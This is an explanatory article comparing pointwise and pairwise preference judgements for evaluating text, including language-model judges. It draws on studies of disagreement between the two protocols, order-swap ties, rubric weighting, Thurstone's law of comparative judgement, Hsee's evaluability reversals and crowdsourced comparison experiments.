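# Pairwise and pointwise preference judgements, and how to combine comparisons made criterion by criterion

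## What do pointwise and pairwise evaluation ask of a judge?

Pointwise and pairwise judgement are the two usual ways to evaluate text that has no answer key. In pointwise judgement, a judge reads one response to a prompt and gives it a score. In pairwise judgement, the judge reads two responses to the same prompt and says which is better, or that they tie. The judge may be a person or a language model instructed to grade (LLM-as-a-judge). Developers use the results to rank models, choose among several responses to one prompt, and train models. The two methods can produce different winners from the same two responses.

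### One prompt, two questions

Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, collected pointwise and pairwise judgements of the same responses. One prompt called for a fill-in-the-blank question of 15 to 30 words, built on the word "peeling", with PersonX and PersonY named once each and PersonX as the only sensible answer. Neither response contains a blank. In Response 1, the two people peel an orange together and the reader must decide who is better at it, with a note in brackets that PersonX is the expert. Response 2 is a short story in which PersonX peels an orange with a knife, PersonY wants a sip of the juice, and PersonX gives in. Its last line contains both the question (who is peeling?) and the answer.

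The human judges filled in almost the same form for both protocols. Only the material they saw and the answers they could give were different.

| Protocol | The judge reads | Wording on the form | Permitted answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointwise | the prompt and one response | Choose one of the following options | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 or 7 |
| Pairwise | the prompt and both responses | Choose one of the following options | Response A, Response B, or Equally Good/Bad (Use Sparingly) |

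Three people scored Response 1 at 4, 4 and 5. Response 2 got 2, 1 and 2, because it ran far too long and broke most of the other rules. Such scores can be converted into a preference by choosing the response with the higher score and treating equal scores as a tie. By this method, Response 1 clearly wins. But when three other people saw the two responses together, two chose Response 2. One thought it made more sense, and the other found Response 1 "kind of boring in comparison".

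Such conflicts are common. Bansal and colleagues converted the scores on 500 pairs into preferences and compared them with people's direct choices. The two disagreed on 59.4% of the pairs. With GPT-3.5-Turbo, an OpenAI model, as the judge under both protocols, they disagreed on 58% of 42,000 pairs. In most of these disagreements, one protocol produced a tie and the other a winner. Outright reversals, where the scores favour one response and the direct choice favours the other, occurred in 14.2% of the pairs judged by people and 8.9% of those judged by the model.

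The human figure of 59.4% overstates the effect of the protocol, because different people did the scoring and the comparing, and people ordinarily disagree with each other. The same study found 62.7% agreement between one person's direct choice and the combined choice of three others, with half credit where only one side chose "equal". Under the same rule, agreement between human scores and human choices is about 63%. The two numbers are not quite comparable, since one person is a noisier judge than a panel of three, but their similarity suggests that a good part of the 59.4% has little to do with the protocol. The model's figure is harder to attribute to disagreement between judges, because the same model gave both judgements.

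### Why the implied preference and the stated one come apart

One reason is that the scale is coarse. About 80% of the responses in the study scored above 4, and GPT-3.5-Turbo gave most of them a 5 or 6, so two responses of unequal quality often got the same score. In *TrustJudge*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2025) give this loss of information as their main explanation. They count a conflict whenever the order of the scores differs from the result of the direct comparison, including when one is a tie and the other a win. With Meta's Llama-3.1-70B as the judge on a five-point scale, they found conflicts in 23.32% of pairs. Their test set was spread evenly over the score levels, which may partly explain why the rate is so much lower than 58%.

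Two responses can receive the same score even when one is better. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) reports a test in which GPT-5 both scored and compared the responses in 7,000 pairs. The model used only about 20 distinct values on a scale from 0 to 100. Scores tied on 3,662 pairs in which one response was known to be better; direct comparison produced a winner in 97.9% of these, with 78.5% accuracy. A tie can also be correct. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two smaller OpenAI models gave paired responses scores that differed on average by 0.19 and 0.36 points out of 10, but still picked winners when they had to compare. On many questions with almost no gap in the scores, the winner changed when the experimenters repeated the comparison. The next section covers how to tell whether a judge is detecting differences or merely declaring winners.

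Seeing a second response also changes what a judge attends to, so coarse scales cannot be the whole explanation. Bansal and colleagues tried a hybrid in which the judge sees both responses but scores each from 1 to 7. On 58% of 500 pairs, the preferences derived from these scores differed from those derived from scoring each response alone, although the scale was the same.

Psychologists knew the effect long before language models. Hsee (1998) found that people valued a dinnerware set of 24 intact pieces above a set of 31 intact pieces plus a few broken ones when they saw each set alone. When they saw the sets side by side, the order reversed. Someone who sees only one set can easily mark it down for broken pieces, but can't easily tell whether 24 pieces is a lot. Hsee and colleagues (1999) later reviewed many studies with similar reversals. People clearly judge the dinnerware better when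 they compare, since the larger set contains everything in the smaller one. But Sunstein (2018), in *On Preferring A to B, While Also Preferring B to A*, warns against generalising, because the reversals themselves don't show which mode of evaluation is reliable, or whether either is.

### Ties and the order swap

Only pairwise evaluation has to show one response before the other, and judges, especially model judges, may favour a position. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, therefore recommend running each comparison twice, with the order swapped the second time, and declaring a win only if the same response wins both times. Otherwise, the result is a tie. In a deliberately hard test, with two similar responses from the same model, GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders on 65% of pairs.

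A tie recorded after an order swap may mean that the responses are equally good or that the judge went by position. Bansal and colleagues gave GPT-3.5-Turbo no tie option, so the 47.1% of pairs they recorded as "equal" were those on which the model's choice flipped with the order. Their human judges, who could choose a tie but were told to do so sparingly, chose one on 30.9% of pairs. These two rates measure different things, and neither is directly comparable with the rate of equal scores, which nobody told the judges to avoid.

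### Whole responses and single criteria

A judge can also assess a response on a single criterion, such as accuracy or clarity, rather than as a whole. A rubric is a list of criteria for a prompt or a pair, often with weights. A verdict is the result of comparing two responses on one criterion, and it can be a win, a tie or a loss, or a grade on a scale such as −2 to 2. Both whole-response and criterion-level judgements can be pointwise or pairwise.

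| | Pointwise | Pairwise |
|---|---|---|
| **Whole response** | MT-Bench grading: GPT-4 gives one response a mark from 1 to 10 | Chatbot Arena: a user votes for one of two responses from anonymous models |
| **One criterion** | Rubric grading: does this response meet this criterion? | Format comparison: which response follows the formatting instructions better? |

Zheng and colleagues introduced both MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions, each with a follow-up, in categories from roleplay to coding, and Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors bring their own questions. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) compares the two protocols on a single criterion, adherence to formatting instructions, using a separate prompt for each. One of its tasks is to summarise how to pay taxes in exactly three paragraphs, with three set keywords and with bullet points in one of the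 paragraphs. Under the pointwise prompt, the judge must check every formatting instruction and then "score the response on a scale of 1-7 (1-worst, 7-best)". Under the pairwise prompt, the judge states which response "better adheres to the text format requirements" by answering A, B or C, where C means a tie. Writing four paragraphs should count against a response under either prompt, even if its tax advice is sound.

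A prompt can mention criteria without being criterion-level. The MT-Bench prompts, for both single marks and comparisons, list helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail as factors to consider, but they give no weights and call for one overall judgement. The judge decides how much depth makes up for an inaccuracy, which is internal aggregation.

### The weighted sum

The usual alternative is to have the judge score each criterion and to do the adding up outside it. Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, describe how this works when developers train a model on rubric scores. The judge receives the prompt, one response and one criterion, and reports whether the response satisfies the criterion, as a yes or no or as a probability. It does this for every criterion in the rubric, and a program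 then applies the weights. In general, if $s_k(y)$ is the score of response $y$ on criterion $k$ and $w_k$ is the weight of that criterion, then

$$S(y) = \sum_k w_k\, s_k(y).$$

Weighted scalarisation turns several pointwise scores into one number. Suppose a rubric has two criteria, accuracy with weight 0.7 and clarity with weight 0.3, and the judge scores each from 1 to 7. Response A gets 6 for accuracy and 4 for clarity. Response B gets 5 for accuracy and 7 for clarity.

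- $S(A) = 0.7 \times 6 + 0.3 \times 4 = 5.4$
- $S(B) = 0.7 \times 5 + 0.3 \times 7 = 5.6$

B wins. With weights of 0.8 on accuracy and 0.2 on clarity, A would have won by the same margin, 5.6 to 5.4, with the same scores from the judge. The responses tie when accuracy has a weight of 0.75, because A leads by one point on accuracy and trails by three on clarity. The formula therefore needs more than a ranking of the responses on each criterion. It treats a point of clarity as worth a fixed amount of accuracy everywhere on the scale, and whoever sets the weights has to specify that amount.

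A judge comparing A and B criterion by criterion would prefer A on accuracy and B on clarity. If the judge records only wins and losses, the one-point and three-point margins are lost. A later section covers several rules for combining such verdicts.

### How researchers test a judge

Most tests of a judge use labelled pairs. Each item has a prompt, a preferred response and a rejected one, and the judge does well if it picks the preferred response. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) lists eight such collections, including RewardBench and JudgeBench, with preferences from people or GPT-4. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) uses a common marking scheme that gives 1 for the right winner, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for the wrong winner. Under this scheme, a judge that ties on 30 pairs out of 100 and gets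 60 of the other 70 right scores 75%, but it would score 86% if ties were excluded.

The best-known result in this field depends on whether ties are counted. Zheng and colleagues found that, excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with human experts in 85% of cases on the opening questions of MT-Bench, whether it compared responses or scored them singly. The humans agreed with one another in 81%. With ties included, GPT-4 agreed with the experts 66% of the time when it compared responses and 60% when it scored them singly, and the humans agreed with one another 63% of the time. GPT-4 produced more ties when it scored responses singly, which the 85% figure doesn't show.

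The test is pairwise even when the judge is pointwise. A pointwise judge passes if it scores the preferred response above the rejected one, whatever the scores are. Scoring every response two points too high doesn't change the result, but it makes the judge a poor guide to whether a response is good enough to send to a customer. Datasets with a reference score for each individual response, such as FLASK and BiGGen Bench, can reveal this error.

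There is also some evidence that pairwise tests favour pairwise methods. Bansal and colleagues trained one scoring model on pointwise judgements and another on pairwise judgements, then used each to pick the best of 64 responses from a small language model. Human judges evaluated the picks against responses from a reference model. When the judges compared responses directly, the pairwise-trained model's picks had a win rate 11.2 points higher than an unselected response, and the pointwise-trained model's picks 5.3 points higher. When they scored each response alone, the gains were 4.3 points for the pairwise-trained model and 5 for the pointwise-trained model.

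Agreement between a judge and people also depends on which pairs are tested. In the MT-Bench data, GPT-4 agreed with people about 70% of the time when the two models being compared were close in quality, and nearly always when they were far apart. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) argues that if the aim is to recover a human ranking, pair-by-pair agreement is an unreliable guide to a judge's quality, because the close pairs that cause most of the inconsistency often matter least for the ranking.

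### Three separate decisions

Anyone who designs an evaluation has to decide whether the judge sees responses side by side, whether it considers the whole response or one criterion at a time, and whether the judge or an outside rule combines the criteria. People often confuse these choices when they argue about comparison. An overall judgement doesn't show which aspects of a response were right or wrong, whether it is a pairwise vote in Chatbot Arena or a pointwise MT-Bench mark. Xie and colleagues raise this as an objection to pairwise judgement, which they say collapses all the criteria into a single comparison, but it doesn't apply to a pairwise comparison on formatting alone. Researchers can confuse the choices in experiments too. If they replace one overall score with pairwise verdicts on separate criteria and a majority vote, they change all three at once and can't tell which change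 caused a better result.

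## What is discriminability, and why might a comparison have more of it?

Discriminability is how reliably a protocol separates responses that differ in quality. It is different from decisiveness, which is how often the protocol produces a winner. When two responses are equally good, the right answer is a tie, so a judge that names a winner has made an error, even if it gives a convincing reason.

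Tripathi and colleagues built a set of such pairs. They took prompts with three formatting instructions each, generated responses that followed all three, and checked the formatting with code. GPT-4 then rewrote each response in a more assertive, wordier or more flattering tone. Since the judges had to assess only formatting, the original and the rewrite should have tied every time.

| Judge | Ties when it compared the two responses | Ties when it scored each one alone |
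|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 7.3% | 88.0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 3.2% | 93.2% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 6.5% | 86.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 2.4% | 84.6% |

All four models picked a winner far more often when they compared responses than when they scored them separately, and because these pairs were equal, every extra pick was a mistake. But a high tie rate on equal pairs doesn't prove much, because a judge that gave every response a 6 would get a perfect result on this test.

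Decisiveness can be mistaken for discriminability, as an invented example shows. Suppose 60 of 100 pairs have a real difference and 40 don't. Judge X names a winner every time and is right on 48 of the 60. Judge Y is right on 42 of the 60, calls 10 ties and gets 8 wrong, but it also correctly declares a tie on 35 of the 40 equal pairs. On a benchmark that includes only pairs with a known winner and gives half a point for a tie, X scores 80% and Y scores 78%. Over all 100 pairs, X is correct on 48 and Y on 77.

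### How to measure it

The most direct measure of discriminability is accuracy on pairs whose order the experimenter already knows. Tripathi and colleagues made such pairs by deliberately breaking formatting instructions. For each prompt, they compared a response that followed all three instructions with others that broke one, two or three. In this plain version of the test, both protocols tended to pick the correct response, especially when the other response broke several instructions. Varying the number of broken instructions helps because almost any judge gets the easy pairs right, so two protocols can only show a difference on the hard ones.

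Accuracy is also the relevant measure in the GPT-5 test described earlier. Direct comparison nearly always produced a winner where the scores had tied, but that only shows that it was decisive. It also picked the better response far more often than the 50% expected from guessing, which is evidence of discriminability. This result slightly overstates the advantage of comparison, because the test includes only pairs on which scoring had already failed, and so leaves out any pair that the scores got right and the comparison got wrong.

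A tie rate is hard to interpret alone, because ties are correct only on equal pairs, and in open-ended tasks usually nobody knows which pairs are equal. Tripathi and colleagues left MT-Bench out of their analysis of ties for this reason. An experimenter can still repeat the comparison several times in both display orders. The judge can't reliably detect a difference if the winner keeps changing, but a consistent winner means it has detected something, though that may be length or tone.

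Researchers who want to rank whole systems often use a different measure. They give each system an average score with a confidence interval, then count the pairs of systems whose intervals don't overlap. *The Mighty ToRR* (2025), a benchmark of questions about tables, takes this measure from Li, Chiang and colleagues (2025), who describe their Arena-Hard benchmark in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-quality Benchmarks*. On one of its datasets, *The Mighty ToRR* separates only 38% of model pairs, and on another just over 71%. When it pools all the datasets, it separates 79%. Pooling adds questions, and more questions narrow the intervals even if the method of judging stays the same.

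The count also depends on the statistical test. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, covers ten models, or 45 pairs. Its main analysis separates 26 of these pairs. An unpaired test, which ignores that all the models attempted the same tasks, separates 20. Correcting for the 45 comparisons would keep 17 of the 26. Requiring the intervals not to overlap is stricter than an ordinary test of the difference. If two averages have the same standard error, their 95% intervals separate only when the averages are 3.9 standard errors apart, whereas the test needs 2.8.

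The separated pairs also may not include the ones people care about most. *AusClinBench* (2026), which tests 28 models on Australian clinical policy, separates 155 of 378 pairs by interval overlap and 154 by corrected paired tests. But neither method separates any two of the five highest-scoring models accessed through commercial interfaces, whose scores run from 82.2% to 92.7%.

These benchmarks don't rely on a judge's preferences, but the same statistics apply to leaderboards that do. An added risk there is that the judge may prefer long responses. If some systems always write more than others, such a judge will separate them very well, with narrow intervals that are far apart, but it will be ranking them by length. A high share of separated pairs is a good sign only if there is other evidence that the order is right.

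Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how well people notice faint signals, offers a measure called $d'$ ("d-prime"). Suppose a judge's scores for better responses average $\mu_1$, its scores for worse ones average $\mu_2$, and both spread around their averages with standard deviation $\sigma$. Then

$$d' = \frac{\mu_1 - \mu_2}{\sigma}.$$

$d'$ is useful because it doesn't depend on how strict the judge is. Suppose two judges only say whether a response is acceptable. One accepts 84% of the good responses and 50% of the bad ones. The other accepts 50% of the good and 16% of the bad. The second judge is much stricter, but both have a $d'$ of about 1, because the 50% point of a normal curve is one standard deviation from both the 16% point and the 84% point. A tie rate, by contrast, changes with the judge's willingness to declare a tie, even if the judge gets no better or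 worse at seeing differences.

### Errors that two responses share

The oldest mathematical argument for comparison comes from the psychologist Louis Thurstone. In *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, Thurstone (1927) began with the fact that people who judge the same pair twice don't always give the same answer. He concluded that the impression a specimen makes must vary between occasions around a typical value, which he used as the specimen's position on the scale. On each occasion, the observer prefers the specimen that makes the stronger impression.

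Let $\sigma_a$ and $\sigma_b$ be the standard deviations of the two impressions, and $\rho$ the correlation between their errors. The difference between the impressions then has variance

$$\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_b^2 - 2\rho\,\sigma_a\sigma_b.$$

If $S_a$ and $S_b$ are the typical values, the chance that the observer prefers A is

$$P(A \succ B) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{S_a - S_b}{\sqrt{\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_b^2 - 2\rho\,\sigma_a\sigma_b}}\right),$$

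where $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below $x$. The argument for comparison rests on the last term of the variance. If something pushes both impressions in the same direction, $\rho$ is positive, the variance shrinks, and the better response wins more often. Thurstone gives the example of someone who looks at two samples of handwriting in a generous mood and sees a little too much merit in both.

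Suppose two responses differ in true quality by 0.5 points. The judge's severity adds an error that shifts all its judgements on one occasion up or down together, with a standard deviation of 1.0. The judge also makes a separate error on each response, with a standard deviation of 0.4.

If the judge scores the responses on separate occasions, it makes a new severity error each time. Each score then has a variance of $1.0^2 + 0.4^2 = 1.16$. The errors are uncorrelated, so the difference between the two scores has a variance of 2.32 and a standard deviation of 1.52. The scores are in the right order with probability $\Phi(0.5/1.52)$, or about 63%.

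If the judge sees both responses on one occasion, the severity error is the same for both. The correlation is $1.0/1.16 = 0.86$, and the variance of the difference falls to $2.32 - 2.00 = 0.32$, which comes only from the two particular errors, $0.4^2 + 0.4^2$. The standard deviation is 0.57, so the judge orders the responses correctly with probability $\Phi(0.5/0.57)$, or about 81%.

The argument depends entirely on severity changing between occasions. Even extreme harshness doesn't affect the order if the judge is equally harsh each time, because the harshness cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. In the table, the gap stays at 0.5 and the particular error at 0.4, and only the amount of variation in severity changes.

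| Standard deviation of severity between occasions | Right order from separate scores | Right order from one comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 81% | 81% |
| 0.2 | 79% | 81% |
| 0.5 | 71% | 81% |
| 1.0 | 63% | 81% |
| 2.0 | 57% | 81% |

The benefit should therefore be large when different people score different responses, since some people mark more generously than others. It should be small for a single language model that uses the same instructions every time and has little randomness in its answers. An evaluator can also get the benefit without a comparison, because one person who scores both responses in the same sitting and the same mood makes the same severity error on both.

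Thurstone didn't count on cancellation for material like this. He described a second effect, contrast, which works against the generous mood. If one sample of handwriting strikes the observer as unusually fine, the other may look worse beside it, which makes $\rho$ negative. He expected contrast to be strong for simple things such as weights and shades of grey, and slight for complex ones such as handwriting and children's drawings. For complex specimens he judged it safe to set $\rho$ to zero, in which case a comparison has no less noise than two separate scores with the same errors.

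Contrast can also undo part of a gain. Suppose the judge in the example makes the same severity error in both judgements, but contrast gives the two remaining errors a correlation of −0.5. The variance of the difference then rises from 0.32 to 0.48, and the judge gets the order right about 76% of the time instead of 81%.

Thurstone's observers had to pick a winner, because his law applies to judgements without an "equal" option. Forced choice is less of a problem in his method than in a single evaluation, because he used the proportion of wins over many judgements. Two equally good specimens would each win about half the time, which would show the tie. Statisticians later developed models that allow ties directly, such as the Rao–Kupper and Davidson models. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, place both in the same family as Thurstone's, in which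 the outcome depends on the difference between the two scale values.

### Gaps that the scale hides

Suppose a judge would score one response 7.3 and another 6.8, but the form accepts only whole numbers. Both round to 7, so the form loses the difference. A comparison can still record it, because the judge only has to say which is higher.

Rounding can also widen a gap. If the two impressions had been 7.6 and 7.1, also half a point apart, they would have become 8 and 7, doubling the gap. If impressions are spread evenly between the marks on the scale, a gap of 0.5 vanishes half the time and grows to a full point the other half. These errors average out over many prompts, so rounding does more harm to a comparison of two particular responses than to a comparison of two systems' average quality.

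The averaging fails when scores pile up at the top of the scale. A judge that gives most responses a 9 or 10 has no scores left to separate the good from the excellent. A large share of pairs then tie, and testing more prompts doesn't recover the differences hidden by the scale's upper limit.

Rounding and unstable severity rarely do serious damage together. A very noisy judge loses little accuracy from rounding because its scores already vary by more than a point. In the earlier example, where separate scores were right 63% of the time, rounding to whole numbers would lower accuracy by less than one percentage point if ties count as half right. A judge with no noise would get every pair with a gap of 0.5 right on a continuous scale, but rounding to whole numbers would make it tie on half of them, lowering its accuracy to 75% under the same rule. A consistent language model is closer to the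 noiseless judge, so coarse scales probably matter more for model judges than changes in severity do.

The argument holds only if the judge's impression is finer than the scale can record. If that impression is only "about a 7", a comparison can't recover a finer one, though it might lead the judge to form one. One alternative to comparison is a finer scale, though a model may use only about 20 of 101 available values, as the GPT-5 test showed. Another is to average the possible scores, weighted by the probability the model gives each one. The next section reports how well this works.

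Pairwise answers are also coarse, with only two or three options, but the dividing line always falls at zero difference, where a judge needs it to rank two responses. Their disadvantage, as in the earlier example of accuracy and clarity, is that they don't record how far apart the two responses are.

### Qualities that are hard to value alone

The arguments so far assume that the judge's idea of quality is fixed and concern how much noise there is in the judgements. Hsee (1996), in *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, argues that seeing two options together can change which attributes affect the judgement.

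Hsee asked 116 students how much they would pay for second-hand music dictionaries. One had 10,000 entries and looked new, and the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. According to Read the Sequences, a website of essays on reasoning, students who saw only one dictionary offered an average of $24 for the newer-looking one and $20 for the larger one. Students who saw both offered, on average, $19 for the newer-looking one and $27 for the larger one.

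As with the dinnerware in the previous section, people who saw only one option relied mainly on the flaw they could easily judge. In Hsee's terms, the number of entries is hard to evaluate independently, so it has less influence in separate than in joint evaluation.

He then tested the idea by predicting a reversal. In a study of 112 students, participants set a salary for one or both of two programmers who would work in an invented language called KY. The first candidate had a grade average of 4.9 out of 5 and had written 10 KY programs. The second had an average of 3.0 and had written 70. Participants who saw only one candidate also rated, from 1 to 4, how clear an idea they had of what each figure meant. These ratings averaged 3.7 for grades and 2.1 for programming experience. As Hsee predicted, people offered more to the candidate with the better grades when they saw only one candidate,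 and more to the experienced one when they saw both.

Both reversals are statistically strong, but in each study the evidence for one of the two preferences is weak. The p-value is about 0.1 for the preference for the new-looking dictionary in separate evaluation, and about the same for the preference for the experienced programmer in joint evaluation. The evidence is stronger that seeing a second option changes people's valuations than that it always turns one clear preference into the opposite one. Hsee also reports that he could produce or remove reversals by changing how easy the attributes were to evaluate, which supports his explanation over a general effect of seeing two things.

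Many qualities of an open-ended response are hard to judge without a comparison. A judge may be satisfied with an answer that lists six common side effects of a drug until it sees another that lists eleven. It can spot spelling mistakes without seeing a second response. If completeness matters more than spelling, scoring responses separately will give spelling too much weight, and collecting more scores won't help because every judge has the same difficulty. Hsee says in his later dinnerware paper that separate evaluations often depend on what is easy to evaluate rather than what is important.

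An attribute that is hard to evaluate on its own isn't always important, though. In one reversal that Hsee reviews, people judged settlements of a dispute with a neighbour. Most people who saw both settlements preferred $600 for themselves and $800 for the neighbour over $500 each. People who rated one settlement at a time mostly favoured the equal split. The comparison made it easier to see that $600 is more than $500, but it also made fairness count for less. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much fairness ought to count.

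The argument also applies only when the judge lacks a reference point. A teacher who has marked hundreds of essays on one topic has a good idea of what a complete one contains. A language model may have similar knowledge of common tasks but much less of unusual ones. In pointwise scoring, an evaluator can also supply the missing reference point, for example by giving the judge a good sample answer or descriptions of answers that deserve a 4 and a 6.

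### Few levels but fine differences

People are bad at placing a single stimulus on a scale. In *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two* (1956), George Miller reviewed experiments in which listeners heard one tone at a time and had to say which of a known set it was. They made no mistakes with two or three tones, but often confused them with five or more. However many tones the set contained, their answers conveyed no more information than sorting the tones perfectly into about six classes would. The limit was about five classes for loudness, about four for the saltiness of a solution, and between ten and fifteen for the position of a pointer on a line.

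Listeners who could identify five high tones in one session and five low tones in another could not identify all ten when the experimenter mixed them. Poor hearing doesn't explain this, because most people can hear far smaller differences between two tones played one after the other. The same argument applied to evaluation is that a judge can sort single responses into only a few levels but can detect much smaller differences when comparing two.

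Miller also describes an experiment in which people judged the position of a marker, answering either with any number from 0 to 100 or with only the values the experimenter used. Their answers conveyed the same amount of information both ways. If scores for text behave the same way, a 100-point scale will not make a judge more precise.

There are good reasons to doubt that text behaves the same way. The limits apply to stimuli that vary in one respect. When tones varied in six respects at once, listeners could distinguish about 150 classes, though they judged each respect less accurately. Responses to a prompt vary in many more than six respects. Miller was also wary of reading too much into the number seven, and suspected that its frequent appearance, including on seven-point rating scales, was a coincidence. The limit was found in people, and Miller's experiments give no reason to expect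 one in a language model. GPT-5 used about 20 of the 101 values, which looks like a similar limit, but a preference for round numbers could produce the same pattern.

A choice between two equally likely options carries one bit of information, the unit Miller uses, while a choice among seven equally likely scores carries 2.8 bits. A single comparison can therefore provide less information in total than a single score, but still let an evaluator identify the better response more reliably.

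### Attention to what differs

Two responses to the same prompt often agree on most points. Suppose two summaries of a contract are almost identical, but one gives the notice period as 30 days and the other as 60. A judge who reads only the first summary has to check every figure in it to find a mistake, and may skip the notice period. A judge who reads both knows that at least one of the two figures is wrong, and knows where to look in the contract.

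In this case, the comparison helps the judge search for mistakes, but only if the judge notices the difference and can work out which summary is right. Without the contract, the judge knows that the summaries conflict but has no better basis for choosing between them. The comparison also doesn't reveal mistakes that the summaries share, such as when both say 30 days and the contract says 60. A shared mistake doesn't affect which summary is better, but it matters to anyone who plans to use the winner.

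The same mechanism can do harm when the visible difference is trivial. If two responses differ only in tone, the judge will notice the tone. Tripathi and colleagues argue that comparison amplifies such differences, and a later section discusses when judges give them too much weight.

This mechanism has less direct evidence than the others. In the hybrid protocol from the previous section, judges saw both responses but scored each one, and seeing a second response changed the scores. That change could come from attention, a new reference point, or contrast. To isolate attention, an experimenter could give a pointwise judge a list of the passages where the two responses differ, without showing it the other response, and measure how much the gap between the protocols shrinks.

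### Does choosing between two have a built-in advantage?

Under signal detection theory, comparison seems to have another, purely mathematical advantage. In a standard result, an observer who chooses between two alternatives has a $d'$ that is $\sqrt{2}$ (about 1.41) times that of an observer who judges one item at a time.

Suppose good and bad responses differ by 1 point on average, and each impression has an independent error with a standard deviation of 1. A judge who sees a single response and must say whether it is good or bad does best with a cut-off halfway between the averages, and is right with probability $\Phi(0.5)$, or 69%.

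Now the judge sees one good and one bad response and must say which is which. It subtracts its second impression from its first. The difference averages +1 if the good response comes first and −1 if it comes second, so the two possibilities are 2 points apart. Its standard deviation is $\sqrt{2}$, because it contains two errors. The possibilities are therefore $2/\sqrt{2} = \sqrt{2}$ standard deviations apart, compared with 1 for the single response. The judge is right with probability $\Phi(1/\sqrt{2})$, or 76%.

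But the second judge saw two responses, and the first saw only one. Suppose a pointwise judge scores the same two responses separately and we subtract the scores. With the same independent errors and no rounding, the difference again averages +1 or −1 with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}$, and the better response gets the higher score 76% of the time. The $\sqrt{2}$ comes from having two observations, which two separate scores provide just as well as one comparison.

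The same factor appears in Thurstone's law, where it accounts for the error in the impression of each specimen and is not an advantage. In his simplest case, all impressions have the same standard deviation and their errors are uncorrelated. The gap between two specimens, measured in those standard deviations, is then 1.4142 times the normal score of the winning share. If one specimen wins 76% of the time, the normal score is 0.71 and the gap is 1. In *A Mental Unit of Measurement*, Thurstone says that every recorded judgement contains at least two such errors.

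Pointwise judgement is less accurate than pairwise judgement if it reduces each score to a yes or no. Suppose the judge decides only whether each of the same two responses is acceptable, with the cut-off halfway between their average scores. It accepts the good response 69% of the time and the bad one 31% of the time. It accepts only the good one in 48% of pairs, only the bad one in 10%, and gives both the same answer in 43%. If each tie counts as half correct, its accuracy is 69%, compared with 76% when the scores are kept. This is the most severe form of the rounding problem, and it affects any rubric whose criteria allow only a yes or no.

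A fair test therefore compares pairwise judgements with the difference between two scores on a reasonably fine scale, using judges who are equally familiar with the task. Shah and colleagues ran a test of this kind with people.

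## What do experiments with people and with model judges show?

### Seven tasks for crowd workers

Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, recruited 100 people on the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk for each of seven tasks and randomly assigned each person to score items or compare them. The scorers typed a number for every item, such as the age of a person in a photograph. The others saw two items at a time and chose the one they thought had the higher number. To make the results comparable, the researchers turned the scores into choices by treating the higher-scored of two consecutive items as the one chosen. They counted a tie as half an error.

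Five of the tasks have correct answers. The other two are rating advertising taglines and rating how relevant images are to the search term "Internet". For these two, the error is the share of answers on which workers disagreed with each other. The figures below come from *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015), which revised several of the original results.

| Task | Error when scoring | Error when comparing | Median time scoring | Median time comparing |
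|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area of a circle | 17% | 6% | 181 s | 98 s |
| Pitch of a piano note | 29% | 20% | 134 s | 66 s |
| Age from a photograph | 17% | 13% | 70 s | 31 s |
| Relevance of an image | 35% | 31% | 185 s | 105 s |
| Distance between two cities | 20% | 17% | 144 s | 84 s |
| Number of spelling mistakes | 42% | 40% | 525 s | 316 s |
| Quality of a tagline | 42% | 44% | 342 s | 251 s |

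Comparison had the lower error on six of the seven tasks, but the gap was large only for circles and piano notes, which are simple stimuli like the tones in Miller's experiments. Comparison hardly helped with spelling, probably because a worker who sees two paragraphs still has to count the mistakes in each.

Comparison shows no advantage for rating taglines, the task most like judging open-ended text. It was two points ahead in the 2014 paper and two points behind in the 2015 paper. Even a clear difference would be hard to interpret, because workers can agree with each other for bad reasons, such as all preferring longer taglines.

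Workers finished the comparison version faster on every task. This may be partly because they gave fewer answers, since one choice covers two items.

Shah and colleagues conclude that people judge differently when they compare two items than when they score each one. If people compared items by scoring each one and subtracting, comparing directly shouldn't reduce the error, but in these results it does. A comparison can therefore provide information that scores don't, even though anyone who has scores can work out which item is higher.

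### How much less noise does a comparison need?

A choice between two items carries less information than a pair of scores, so the protocol with the lower error rate per answer may not give better estimates from many answers. Shah and colleagues analysed this with a version of Thurstone's model in which a score is an item's true quality plus a random error with standard deviation $\sigma_c$. A comparison depends on the true difference between two items plus a random error with standard deviation $\sigma_o$, but it records only which item was judged better.

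Suppose there are $d$ items and $n$ judgements, spread evenly, and no item's quality is further than $B$ from the average. The researchers asked how large the average squared error per item would be in the worst case, using the best possible method of estimation. For scores, it is

$$\frac{d\,\sigma_c^2}{n}.$$

For comparisons, they could only show that it lies between two limits:

$$0.0008\,\kappa\,\frac{d\,\sigma_o^2}{n} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{5}{\kappa^2}\,\frac{d\,\sigma_o^2}{n}, \qquad \kappa = \Phi\!\left(\frac{2B}{\sigma_o}\right)\left[1-\Phi\!\left(\frac{2B}{\sigma_o}\right)\right].$$

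The factor $d/n$ appears in every expression and cancels, so once there are enough judgements, the better protocol depends on the two noise levels and the range of quality, not on the number of items or the exact number of judgements.

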